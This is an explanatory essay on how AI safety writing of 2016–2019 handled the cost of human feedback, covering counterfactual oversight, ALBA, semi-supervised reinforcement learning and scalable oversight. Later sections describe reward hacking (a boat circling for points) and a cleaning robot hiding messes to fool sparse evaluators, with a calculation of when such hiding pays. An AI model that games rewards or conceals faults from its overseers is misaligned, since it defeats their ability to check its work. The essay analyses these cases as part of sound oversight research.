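# What AI safety writing of 2016–2019 assumed about the cost of human feedback

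## What human feedback costs when training an AI agent

In machine learning, human feedback is a person's judgement of something a system has done, which developers use to train the system further. Each judgement is called a label, and it can be a score for a finished task or a choice between two short video clips of the system at work. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm that their designers did not intend. Between 2016 and 2019, several influential texts in that field assumed that labels cost so much that people could supply them only rarely, and they proposed training methods shaped by that assumption.

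A small, overlapping group wrote these texts. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, according to a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2021). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) lists Christiano first and Jan Leike, of the London laboratory DeepMind, second. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) continued the work, mostly at DeepMind, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

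### Learning a game from its score

All of these authors had reinforcement learning in mind, which is training by trial and reward. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, explained it to a general audience with Breakout, an Atari video game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for each brick knocked out. The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives an observation, here the pixels on the screen, and returns an action, such as moving the paddle left. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. An episode is one game, from the first ball to the last. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here the change in the score.

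Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the quantity to maximise as the sum of future rewards, each discounted by how far off it is:

R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a point now counts for more than a point later. The system, DQN (deep Q-network), uses a neural network with several layers, hence "deep", to estimate R for every action open to the agent. DQN begins by acting at random. Over the first million frames of the 2013 experiments, the share of random actions fell to one in ten, and the rest of the time the agent took the action with the highest estimate. When a point arrives, the algorithm raises its estimates for the actions that led up to it. This was enough for DQN to find a strategy in Breakout that takes some foresight.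 It dug a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball knocked out bricks from behind.

By 2015 DeepMind had trained DQN on 49 Atari games, and it played 29 of them at human level or better. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that DQN practiced each game for 200 million frames, or about 924 hours, while the professional player whose scores served as the benchmark practiced for roughly two hours. In Frostbite, a game about building an igloo, DQN still scored less than a tenth of what the professional did after its 924 hours. A later variant reached 46% of the professional's score after 231 hours, but was barely better than random play after two hours. Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on video, they were scoring about as well as the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

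Part of the explanation is that people start with relevant knowledge. Anyone who sits down to Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas DQN was trained from scratch on each game. The reward is also hard to learn from. Mnih and colleagues described it as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed", and noted that feedback on an action may come thousands of steps later. When a brick breaks, any of the last few hundred paddle movements could be responsible. One game isn't enough to determine which, so the algorithm has to average over a very large number of games.

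In 2016, researchers normally expected to train an agent on hundreds of hours of play per game, which they could afford because simulated play is cheap. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, cites a 2019 system that processed a billion frames of a simulated 3D environment for $25. The largest Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion a few years later, which is 47.6 years of play. Dorner estimated that, over the same period, the number of frames needed to reach a given Atari score halved every 10 to 18 months. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) used a benchmark that allows an agent about two hours of play, and *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) claims human-level results with human-level efficiency in its subtitle.

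### Where the reward comes from

An Atari game automatically computes the score used as the agent's reward, and the ten-millionth reward takes no more work to produce than the first. Leike and colleagues pointed out that answering emails, engineering software and running a business have no such built-in score. The standard for doing these tasks well exists only in the intentions of the person who wants them done.

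Designers can try to write a reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues considered a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but nobody knows exactly which one, and a simple approximation can lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Amodei and colleagues gave a similar example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no messes and can earn that reward by covering them up. The designer would rather use the judgement of a user who has "spent a few hours looking at the result in detail", which is the ground-truth evaluation. "Is there any visible dirt on the floor?" is a proxy, a signal that takes less effort to obtain and usually, but not always, agrees with the user's careful judgement.

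If a person supplied every reward for DQN learning Breakout, they would have to watch all 924 hours of play and respond whenever something good or bad happened. At 40 hours a week, that is 23 weeks of work for one game and nearly 22 years for all 49. The person would also slow training down, because an agent can play much faster than anyone can watch. Dorner records that MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system, trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. Researchers also seldom train an agent only once. They change a setting and run it again, and someone has to watch the new agent make new mistakes. Christiano and colleagues called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and wrote that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

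### A formula for the cost

Simple accounting shows where the money goes. Let N be the number of episodes the agent plays and e the cost of one episode, mainly computing time. Let F be the number of labels and h the cost of one label, mainly a person's time. Then:

total cost = N·e + F·h

In an invented example, an agent needs a million episodes at a tenth of a cent each, and a person charges $1 to watch and score each one.

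| Share of episodes labelled | Labels (F) | Agent's experience (N·e) | Human labels (F·h) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | $1,000 | $100 | $1,100 |

When the person scores every episode, labels make up 99.9% of the total cost, and faster computers would save almost nothing. Labelling one episode in a hundred cuts the total by a factor of 91. Labels and computing cost the same when F/N = e/h, which here means labelling one episode in a thousand. If the person labels fewer episodes than that, even free labels would save less than half of the remaining cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that the computing cost of its Atari experiments was already comparable to the cost of non-expert labels.

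The formula treats N and F as independent, but an agent that gets fewer labels may need more episodes to learn the same task. Amodei and colleagues observed that an agent that learned only from its labelled episodes would generally learn very slowly, so the hard part is to cut F without an offsetting rise in N. The formula also leaves open how large e is. It is tiny in a simulator, but Dorner notes that physical robots are often fragile, slow or costly to run. If an hour of robot time costs $20 and judging that hour costs another $20, labelling everything only doubles the total cost. Feedback scarcity, the assumption that only a small share of behaviour can ever be labelled, therefore depends on h being large relative to e. The assumption was most plausible for agents that practise in fast simulators, where most deep reinforcement learning of the period took place.

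### Four meanings of scarce feedback

Writers who call human feedback scarce may mean that each label is expensive, that labels cover few episodes, that labels go out of date, or that the judgement is too slow or too hard for a person. The texts of 2016 to 2019 mix these meanings, sometimes within a sentence, although a remedy for one problem can leave the others unsolved. For example, Amodei and colleagues discuss whether an agent should check risky actions with a human, and object that there may be too many actions for this to be practical, or that the actions may come too fast for a human to judge. Hiring more people would help with the number of actions but do little about their speed.

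Price, h in the formula, is the cost of a single label, and it depends heavily on what the person has to do. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the average answer took three to five seconds. A user who spends two hours inspecting a cleaned office also produces one label, but with roughly 1,800 times the labour. Designers can lower the price by asking an easier question, though the answer may be only a proxy for what they wanted to know.

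Coverage is the share of the agent's behaviour that anyone judges, F/N. With a fixed budget, a high price per label leads to low coverage, but coverage can be low even when labels are cheap, because N can be enormous. For example, 10,000 labels might cover all of a small experiment but almost none of a run with a billion episodes. Amodei and colleagues worried that low coverage could lead to harmful behaviour through "bad extrapolations from limited samples". As a way to study the problem, they discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a few episodes but is scored on all of them.

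Staleness concerns how long a label stays useful. Labels for image classification hardly go stale, because once someone has marked a photograph as showing a cat, every model trained afterwards can use that label. If m models share the same labels, the cost per model is only F·h/m. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, a copy of an essay by Christiano, gives two reasons why this sharing breaks down. Where a system could produce a vast range of outputs, a person's score for one system's answer says little about the different answers that another system gives. And where a system acts in an environment, different algorithms end up in different situations. The same problem arises within a single training run. A beginner at Breakout loses the ball within seconds, so labels from the first hour are nearly all about missed balls, and none of them help to judge whether digging a tunnel is a good idea. Labels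 on what the current version of the agent does are called on-policy feedback, and they become less useful as the policy changes. If training passes through k stages and each needs b fresh labels, F is k·b and m is 1. Cheaper labels reduce the total cost, but a person must still be available throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using labels from only the start of the run, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any.

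The remaining meaning of "cost" is difficulty. Some judgements take a person too long to be useful in training, and others a person cannot make reliably at all. Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, but they also expected that developers would eventually want to train agents in domains "too complex for humans to evaluate directly". Running a business, one of their examples of a complex task, presents both difficulties. A strategy's results may take years to appear, and even then the owner may be unable to tell whether the strategy was good or just lucky. A slow judgement still fits the formula, as a very large h, but one beyond the person's ability does not, because a larger budget then buys more labels without making any of them more likely to be right.

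## Christiano's early posts and ALBA, to February 2016

Christiano was already writing about the cost of human oversight on his blog, AI Control, before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in the summer of 2016. The work was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's web page on his $50,000 grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), includes his project summary, in which he wrote that human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI becomes more capable. He was one of 37 researchers awarded a total of $6.5 million in the first round of the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

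The posts are harder to date than the grant because the copies on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI, are undated. Christiano last edited the blog's index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016), on 2 February 2016. It lists 41 posts, including "Human in counterfactual loop" and "Efficient feedback", so both were probably online by then. "Counterfactual oversight vs. training data" isn't listed. It must be later than "Human in counterfactual loop", since it opens with Christiano remarking how much he had recently written about counterfactual oversight. ALBA, a training scheme that brings the ideas together, isn't listed either; Christiano published it later that February.

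### Asking a person once in 100,000 decisions

Discussions of automated trading, heavy machinery and weapons usually distinguish systems that act alone, systems that do what a person tells them, and systems that a person watches and can override. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposed a fourth arrangement, which he also called counterfactual oversight. The system almost never asks a person for advice, but always does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. Each decision goes through the same steps:

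1. The system tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, for which Christiano suggested 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends a person the relevant context and asks for advice. The answer can arrive long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would eventually advise if it had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.
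4. The few real answers serve as training data for later predictions.

The overseer's answer therefore never changes the decision it is about, so the overseer can be slow. A machine may decide in a second something that an overseer needs an hour to think through. Christiano counted the extra time as an advantage, because overseers who can think for longer make fewer mistakes. He even imagined a whole democracy as the overseer, though he admitted there would be "a few practical issues".

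At 0.001%, the system consults someone about one decision in 100,000. If a careful review takes an hour, one reviewer working eight hours a day is enough for 800,000 decisions a day. That many decisions would come from about 555 machines each making one a minute around the clock, or nine making one a second. Reviewing all 800,000 would take 400 people working full-time for a year. At $50 an hour, the one reviewer costs $400 a day, or a twentieth of a cent per decision.

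Christiano also pictured an even more generous case, in which one person oversees a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully reviews a few decisions each day, or even each month. With 5,000 machines and five reviews a day, a one-in-100,000 chance of reviewing each decision is right only if each machine makes about 100 decisions a day. If each machine made a decision every second, five reviews a day would cover about one decision in 86 million.

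In the cost formula, the coin's probability p is the coverage, F/N, and oversight adds p·h to the cost of each decision. The price of a label can therefore rise without raising that cost, as long as p falls in proportion. One-hour reviews of one decision in 100,000 cost as much as one-minute reviews of one in 1,667. Most other attempts to economise on labels try to reduce h with easier questions or cheaper workers. Christiano preferred the long reviews and relied on prediction to make p tiny.

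Christiano gave two reasons for consulting the overseer at least occasionally, rather than letting p fall to zero. The first was that a person consulted only once a century might forget what the job was. He thought this a very weak requirement, because an operator with thousands of machines would get plenty of practice even if each machine rarely consulted them. The second was that the predictor needs data, though a better predictor needs less. Someone who hears a colleague say "Please be careful with those boxes" can work out that the colleague would object to dropping them, without having seen many examples of dropped boxes. Christiano expected a sophisticated AI to learn about its overseer in the same way, from very few direct observations and a lot of related information. A weak system might have to consult its overseer regularly, although many similar systems could share the answers,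 which would reduce the feedback needed for each one.

He concluded that for powerful AI systems, effective human oversight "may be cheaper than it appears". He also suggested that it could cost less than paying engineers to write a correct decision rule for every domain, since the overseer needs no extensive training in advance and can consider things that are hard to formalise. For example, a trading rule that buys any asset whose price should rise tomorrow may end up with a frozen asset, or make a purchase that is legal but politically disastrous. A person looking at the case would notice the problem, and good predictions of that person's judgment would reflect this.

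The saving depends on how good the predictor is. Christiano argued that if it is strong, any failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that would also have happened with a human in charge. With a weak predictor, the system will make mistakes that a person watching would have caught. To test a predictor, Christiano proposed recording the circumstances of past decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI or an unaided human better predicts what they conclude. He did not guarantee that strong predictors would exist for every autonomous system people build, but he was certain that good enough ones would exist by the time AI reached broadly human level, because a predictor of human judgement never has to be better than human. The post reports no experiment, and it uses 0.001% to illustrate a small number, not to estimate how many labels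 a predictor needs.

### What a random sample guarantees

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano conceded that coin tosses look like an odd way to run a machine, but argued that the idea is close to what developers of supervised learning systems, which learn from labelled examples, would do anyway. Normally they collect and label data, train a system on it and then deploy the system. But the world may change, making the training data less relevant, or the data may contain a coincidence that does not hold elsewhere. For example, if every bad purchase in a company's old records came from one supplier, a system trained on those records to approve purchases may learn to reject that supplier's purchases instead of recognising what made them bad.

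The obvious remedy is to keep labelling after deployment, using cases like those the system meets. If the system acts often, nobody can label every case, so a person labels a small random subset. Counterfactual oversight adds the requirement that each case be selected for labelling only after the system has made its decision, and that the system be unable to predict the selection.

The condition matters because of a simple fact about probability. Let x be a case and y the system's decision. If the coin toss is independent of both, then

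P(x, y | labelled) = P(x, y | not labelled)

so labelled and unlabelled cases have the same distribution, and the average score on the labelled ones is an unbiased estimate of the average over all of them. A system cannot behave well only when someone will check, because at the moment of decision it has no way to tell. Nor can drift open a gap between the two groups, since the labelled cases are as recent as the rest. Christiano called this a formal guarantee that training and test data can't differ noticeably. He thought it overkill for most purposes, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases. What he wanted was a method that would hold up in extreme cases and was still fairly cheap, to show that the problem has a solution.

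In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) drew a similar equivalence for a related proposal, an AI that answers questions and learns only from randomly chosen episodes.

The guarantee concerns averages. Labelling a small random sample can show that a system usually behaves well, but it can't rule out an occasional disaster. If the reviewer above, who labels eight decisions a day, or 2,000 in a year of 250 working days, finds that all 2,000 are good, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/2,000 of all decisions, or 0.15%, are bad. But the machines made 200 million decisions that year, so as many as 300,000 could be bad. That may be acceptable for a system that sorts photographs, but it plainly isn't for one that operates heavy machinery. Getting the bound down to one bad decision in a million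 would take three million labels.

Christiano also argued that a sophisticated semi-supervised learner, which learns from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, should need about as much data in total as a learner that uses no labels. It can learn most of what it must know about the world from unlabelled experience, and needs labels only to learn which outcomes the overseer prefers. He inferred that "the availability of training data is not a deal-breaker". This changed his earlier view that training with humans could never define correct behaviour for a sophisticated AI, and could only supply hints towards goals that developers specified in some other way. He observed that most practising AI researchers had never had that worry.

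The claim covers only the limit in which learners are very good. Christiano was much less optimistic about how many labels a learner needed in 2016.

### Scores that the next model cannot use

A method that looks cheap for a powerful future AI may be too expensive to test today. Arbital's copy of "Efficient feedback" illustrates this problem with a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The usual way to train one is to have people write answers to many questions and store the pairs in a database, which any number of models can learn from. Christiano found this unsatisfactory for several reasons. An answer that differs from the human one counts as wrong even if it is just as good. The system must also answer as a person would, so it can't learn to admit ignorance about something everybody knows, or to give stiff, formulaic answers if those are the clearest it can manage. In a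 longer conversation, its mistakes prompt replies from users that would not occur in a human conversation, and the database doesn't show how to respond to them.

It would be better to have a person score the system's own answers, but these are the labels that lose value when the model changes. A 3 out of 10 for model A's vague paragraph is no use as a score for model B's precise list with one dangerous error, and it loses much of its value even for A once A stops writing vague paragraphs.

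As an invented example, suppose a research group trains 20 models to compare 20 ideas, and a written answer and a score each cost $1. If all the models learn from one database of 100,000 written answers, the database costs $100,000, or $5,000 per model. If each model instead trains on scores for its own answers, with five rounds of 10,000 new scores, it uses half as many labels as the database contains but costs $50,000, ten times as much. The 20 models together then cost $1 million.

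Christiano thought the cost of human feedback was a particularly hard constraint for work on controlling AI, because he expected the safer methods to involve more human interaction than their rivals. He wrote that it was already "a serious obstacle to concrete research", and gave the example of training a model to explain its own behaviour. There are countless possible explanations, the right one depends on the model, and explanations that people wrote in advance may look nothing like the model's own. He knew of nobody who had trained a model in this way, and believed the cost of feedback was a main reason. He wrote only that cost "may be" an obstacle in the long term, which is compatible with his optimism about counterfactual oversight only if learners improve enough to need very few labels.

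Christiano suggested several ways to get more from each label. One was to train a second model, the evaluator, to predict the person's ratings, so that it could rate every answer while the person rated only a few. Later texts call this a reward model. It makes scores partly reusable, because what it learns from ratings of one system's answers may also apply to another's. He was unsure whether people should give the evaluator scores or comparisons between two answers. Comparisons don't need to be adjusted as the system improves, whereas an answer that earned 8 out of 10 when an early model produced it might deserve 4 from a later one.

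Another suggestion was active learning, in which the person labels the cases that would teach the learner most. Christiano later gave an example of this to Davey (2016), in *Supervising AI Growth*. A phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call, which it has never done before. Because the case is unlike any earlier one, the phone passes it to an evaluator at the company, who asks the owner about it and decides whether such interruptions are welcome. One such label may teach the phone as much as thousands of labels for routine alerts. But cases chosen because they are puzzling aren't a random sample, so the argument above doesn't show that a system that does well on them will do well on the rest. A developer who wants both the efficiency and the guarantee has to pay for two sets of labels.

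Christiano also suggested semi-supervised learning, here meaning the combination of a person's feedback with the labelled and unlabelled data a developer already has. A question-answering system, for instance, could first learn from ordinary text and a database of human answers. It would then need the person's scores only for what it couldn't learn from those sources. Christiano noted that traditional labelled data are scarce in the usual research problem, whereas here they would be plentiful and feedback on the system's own answers would be scarce.

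### ALBA: one person and a chain of agents

In all of these proposals, every label still comes from a person. With ALBA, Christiano tried to hand most of the labelling to trained agents. He had sketched the idea earlier in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. The process is limited by the technology rather than by the first overseer's abilities.

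ALBA alternates between two operations. Amplification turns a fast agent A into a slower and more capable agent B, by combining many copies of A. Distillation trains a new fast agent, with B as its overseer. Starting from a person, H, the scheme runs as follows:

1. H trains the weakest agent, A₀. On each round A₀ receives an input and produces an output. With a small probability ε, the training algorithm asks H to give the output a reward. On the other rounds there is no reward.
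2. Many copies of A₀, working together and taking their time, form B₁.
3. B₁ trains a new agent, A₁. Again the algorithm asks for a reward with probability ε, but this time B₁ supplies it.
4. Copies of A₁ form B₂, which trains A₂, and so on up the chain.

H directly oversees only A₀. Every agent above it learns from rewards that other agents compute, and H influences the top agent through each agent in between.

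In Christiano's *alba*, a program he wrote to spell out the scheme, the copies cooperate by asking each other questions. An agent with a hard question can put an easier one to a fresh copy and use the reply in its own answer. If asked which of two warehouses a firm should rent, it might have one copy compare the rents and another estimate the transport costs, and each of those could start further copies. No single copy has to be clever. The combination can do better than any of its members because it spends far more time on the question, much as a committee with a month to report may give better advice than any member could on the spot. Whether such a combination reliably does better was an open question, which the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification took up.

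Christiano expected people to do less and less of the evaluation. In October 2016 he described to Davey a series of systems in which the first helps to evaluate a more capable second, and the second is then used to train a third. Human trainers still have a say, but it shrinks until "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior". Apart from cost, his reason was that people need help from other machines to evaluate a machine that knows more than they do. A person who hasn't mastered chess, for example, may criticise a move and realise only later that it was right. He also worried that values might be lost along the way, as in a large organisation that pursues goals none of its members would choose. In ALBA, if A₀ has misunderstood H, then B₁ consists entirely of agents with the same misunderstanding, and no person checks what B₁ rewards.

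### How much supervision a developer can afford

Christiano wanted ALBA to be both well behaved and efficient. In his slides for a January 2017 talk, *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) asks for an aligned version of each kind of AI, one that does what its overseers want and is nearly as efficient as the ordinary version. If the aligned version is much less efficient, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Supervision that makes an agent a thousand times as expensive would not meet this requirement, however well it worked.

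This requirement sets a limit on ε. Let c be the cost of running the learner for one round and s the cost of supervising one round. The average cost of a round is then

c + ε·s

Supervision costs no more than running the learner if ε·s ≤ c, or

ε ≤ c/s

The affordable share of supervised rounds is thus roughly the cost of running the learner divided by the cost of supervision. At that share, the aligned agent costs twice as much to train as an unsupervised one. A developer who will accept only 10% extra can use only a tenth as many labels.

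This comparison of four possible overseers assumes that a round of the learner costs a hundredth of a cent, so a million rounds cost $100. It also assumes that human time costs $50 an hour and that each call to an earlier agent costs the same as a round of the learner.

| Overseer | Cost of one judgement (s) | Affordable share (ε) | Supervised rounds per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person for one hour | $50.00 | 0.0002% | 2 |
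| A person for ten minutes, with 1,000 calls to an earlier agent | $8.43 | 0.0012% | 12 |
| An amplified agent, 1,000 calls | $0.10 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| An amplified agent, 100 calls | $0.01 | 1% | 10,000 |

A person who thinks for an hour about each round can supervise two rounds in a million. The invented prices aren't the only reason the figure is so low. Christiano told Davey that a good evaluation might mean "several hours analyzing a decision that the machine made in one second". If the machine costs $1 an hour and the person spends three hours at $50 an hour, the affordable share is one decision in 540,000. Replacing the person with 1,000 calls to an earlier agent raises the share 500-fold, but 99.9% of rounds still get no reward.

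Cheaper computing doesn't remove the gap, because if the cost of every agent halves, c and s in the last two rows both halve and their ratio stays the same. Amplification improves a judgement by spending more computation on it, so the overseer will normally cost much more per round than the learner. A developer could close the gap by letting B make fewer calls, but then B might judge no better than the agent it is supposed to train. When the overseer is a person, cheaper computing makes the ratio worse, because c falls while the person's wage does not.

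The chain also does not necessarily save human time. In the third row, the 1,000 supervised rounds require a million calls to the earlier agent. If that agent is A₀ and H is still training it on two rounds in every million, H gives two judgements, as many as if H had supervised the new agent directly. But the new agent receives 1,000 rewards instead of two, for an extra $100 of computing, and H spends the two hours teaching a weak agent whose behaviour a person can still judge.

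The second row matters because Christiano did not always leave the person out of the upper levels. In the *alba* code, amplification uses only copies of the agent, but in the slides a year later, "agent+expert work together and think longer" at every step after the first. Ten minutes of an expert's time moves the affordable share most of the way back to its starting value. An expert at every level may well make the scheme safer, since someone could notice an early misunderstanding before it spreads, but human time would again account for most of the cost of labels at each level.

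### The learner that ALBA still needed

Whichever overseer a developer chooses, the learner has to do well on all its rounds after seeing a reward on very few of them. This is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and in February 2016 nobody had an algorithm that did it well enough for ALBA. Christiano soon set it out as a separate research problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have been a poor substitute because it would have learned only from the supervised rounds. If 0.1% of rounds were supervised, an agent that needed a million rewards would have to play a billion rounds, which in the example raises the cost of running it from $100 to $100,000.

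H's training of A₀ and every later distillation depend on this missing algorithm. Counterfactual oversight at one decision in 100,000 also depends on it, because the predictor has to fill in the other 99,999. Random sampling doesn't, because the learner performs equally well in labelled and unlabelled rounds, however good or bad it is. Amplification doesn't depend on it either, although it has to start from an agent that has already been trained.

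Christiano's program *alba* has a stand-in where it needs a powerful learning algorithm, and he warned that the main function won't work until someone replaces the stand-in with a real algorithm for combined imitation and reinforcement learning. A second version does run, using a "learner" that memorises what the overseer did and asks again whenever it meets a new situation. This would eventually save a lot of questions in a small, repetitive task, but almost every message in a conversation is new, so the overseer would have to answer nearly all of them. Christiano wished users good luck in getting it to do anything, and wrote that the scheme had "deal-breaking problems" and would definitely not be aligned if used with powerful AI.

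As in his earlier posts, Christiano expected the missing learner to be developed because labels are only a small part of the information available to a capable system. The system also has its unlabelled experience, other records of what people want and general knowledge it has already acquired. Someone who understands offices, dirt and people needs very little instruction to clean an office well. In "Efficient feedback" he also noted that semi-supervised and active learning were both standard topics in machine learning, so researchers with no interest in safety had their own reasons to make progress on them.

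The argument is stronger for some agents in the chain than for others. A₀ is the weakest, and according to Christiano a weak system may need to consult its overseer regularly. But A₀'s overseer is a person, which makes it the most expensive in the chain. Developers might have to pay for A₀'s labels once and spread the cost over everything they build on top of it. Further up the chain, labels are cheaper and the learners are stronger, but the overseer may be more capable than any human. Christiano's assurance that a predictor "never" needs superhuman ability applied to predicting people, and doesn't cover an agent that has to anticipate the rewards of B₅. When he presented the scheme in January 2017, he still listed semi-supervised learning among the problems to solve.

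## Semi-supervised reinforcement learning and the concrete-problems paper, 2016

In May 2016 Christiano published a blog post, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", that presented building the learner ALBA lacked as a separate research problem. The agent sees its reward only in labelled episodes but should quickly learn to do well in the unlabelled ones too.

Christiano distinguished two versions of the problem. In the random version, every episode has the same chance of getting a label, as in counterfactual oversight. In the active version, the agent can request its reward on any episode, but has to keep both its requests and its training time low. For example, an agent that has learned how much reward it gets for breaking a brick in Breakout can save its requests for something it hasn't seen before.

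Christiano cared about the problem because an objective is easier to design when a person can take the time to evaluate it. An automatic reward has to be a rule that a computer can apply millions of times, so its designer must foresee every way of satisfying the rule without doing the job. A person judging a finished episode only has to look at what happened. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high reward although it lost every race. The designers had not foreseen this, but anyone watching the race would have rated the boat poorly. A person could supply such ratings during training if the agent needed few enough of them.

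### Scoring a learner at N + 1000F

To compare learners, Christiano suggested adding up the episodes and the labels each one uses, with a heavy weight on the labels:

score = N + 1000·F

A lower score is better. For a learner that plays 10,000 episodes, the score depends almost entirely on how many of them have labels:

| Share of episodes labelled | Labels (F) | 1000·F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
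| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,010,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

This is the cost formula N·e + F·h divided by e, so the factor 1000 is h/e. It assumes that one label costs as much as 1,000 episodes, as in the earlier example of a $1 label and an episode costing a tenth of a cent. That is reasonable for a fast simulator. If a robot's time cost as much as its judge's, the factor would be 1, and labelling a tenth of the episodes instead of all of them would only cut the score from 20,000 to 11,000. A fixed factor also assigns the same cost to a glance at a video clip and a two-hour inspection.

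The table assumes that the learner needs 10,000 episodes however few of them have labels. The simplest method, which ignores the unlabelled episodes and applies an ordinary algorithm to the others, needs more episodes as labels become rarer. If the ordinary algorithm needs 10,000 rewards and 10% of episodes have labels, the method has to play 100,000 episodes, for a score of 10,100,000, which is slightly worse than labelling everything. With labels on 0.1%, it has to play ten million episodes, and its score roughly doubles to 20 million.

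A learner that gets anything useful out of unlabelled episodes can play many more episodes without doing worse overall. With 0.1% of episodes labelled, the score is 2N, so it could play five million episodes, 500 times as many as the fully labelled learner, and still come out slightly ahead. Amodei and colleagues, who drew heavily on Christiano's post, hoped for a much more efficient agent, one that would learn almost as quickly and robustly as if it had seen every reward.

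### Scalable oversight as a problem of price

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, a month after the post. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. Or the designer may have the right objective, or at least a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but find this too expensive to do often. Or the objective may be fine and the harm comes from how the system learns. Amodei and colleagues named the second problem scalable oversight. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman described scalable oversight as the problem of pursuing goals for which feedback is "very expensive".

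The definition assumes that a correct judgement exists and that the designer could get it by paying. Of the four meanings of scarce feedback, it therefore includes price and coverage, but not judgements that nobody can make reliably.

The paper's cleaning robot should throw out things that probably belong to no one, such as a stray sweet wrapper, and put aside things that might belong to someone, such as a stray phone. It could ask the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but not about every object. Amodei and colleagues proposed to make the most of this "limited oversight budget" by evaluating the true objective a few times and an imperfect proxy frequently. The designer supplies the proxy or the agent learns it.

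A robot can learn a series of proxies, each easier to obtain than the last. From a few detailed human evaluations, it might learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good approximation of the full evaluation, and later that a check for visible dirt takes less effort and is still useful. As an invented example, suppose a detailed evaluation takes two hours, an answer takes five seconds, and the robot checks for dirt with its own camera. Detailed evaluations of 1,000 cleanings would take 2,000 hours. Ten detailed evaluations and 200 quick answers would take just over 20 hours, and the robot would check the other cleanings with its camera.

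The robot also has to learn when each proxy is reliable. The camera check may work on a white floor and fail on a dark carpet, and only a more time-consuming judgement can show whether it has worked.

### When hiding a mess still pays

A robot that is rewarded whenever its user smiles can earn the reward with less work by sweeping the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues argued that the robot no longer benefits from this if it uses smiles only to predict a rare but reliable evaluation. Hiding the mess makes the user smile without improving the real reward, which only makes smiles a worse predictor. They added that such an agent may even have an incentive to be open with its user, since it benefits from knowing whether its decisions will deserve a high reward.

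A small calculation shows what the argument needs. Let an evaluator award 1 point for a room that looks clean and 0 if they find a hidden mess. Cleaning properly costs the robot c points of effort, hiding costs nothing, and a careful evaluator finds a hidden mess with probability d. The robot can expect 1 − c from cleaning and 1 − d from hiding, so hiding pays whenever

d < c

If c is 0.2, hiding a mess is unprofitable when the evaluator finds one hidden mess in four, but not when the evaluator finds one in ten. The condition does not depend on the share of episodes that are labeled, so for an agent that already knows d and cares about its real reward in every episode, evaluating one episode in 1,000 deters hiding as well as evaluating one in two.

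A learning agent doesn't know d, so the number of labels matters. Suppose ten of 10,000 episodes, chosen at random, have labels, and the robot hides a mess in 5% of episodes. The chance that none of the ten labels falls on a hidden mess is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If none does, the robot has no evidence against trusting the smile, and further training will push it towards more hiding. If it ends up hiding a mess in every episode, the first label on a hidden mess arrives after 1,000 episodes on average. That is a short delay in a simulator, but nearly three years for a robot that cleans once a day. Random labelling will eventually catch the mistake if it continues, but active learning may not, because an agent that asks only about episodes it finds puzzling has no reason to ask about a user who looks delighted.

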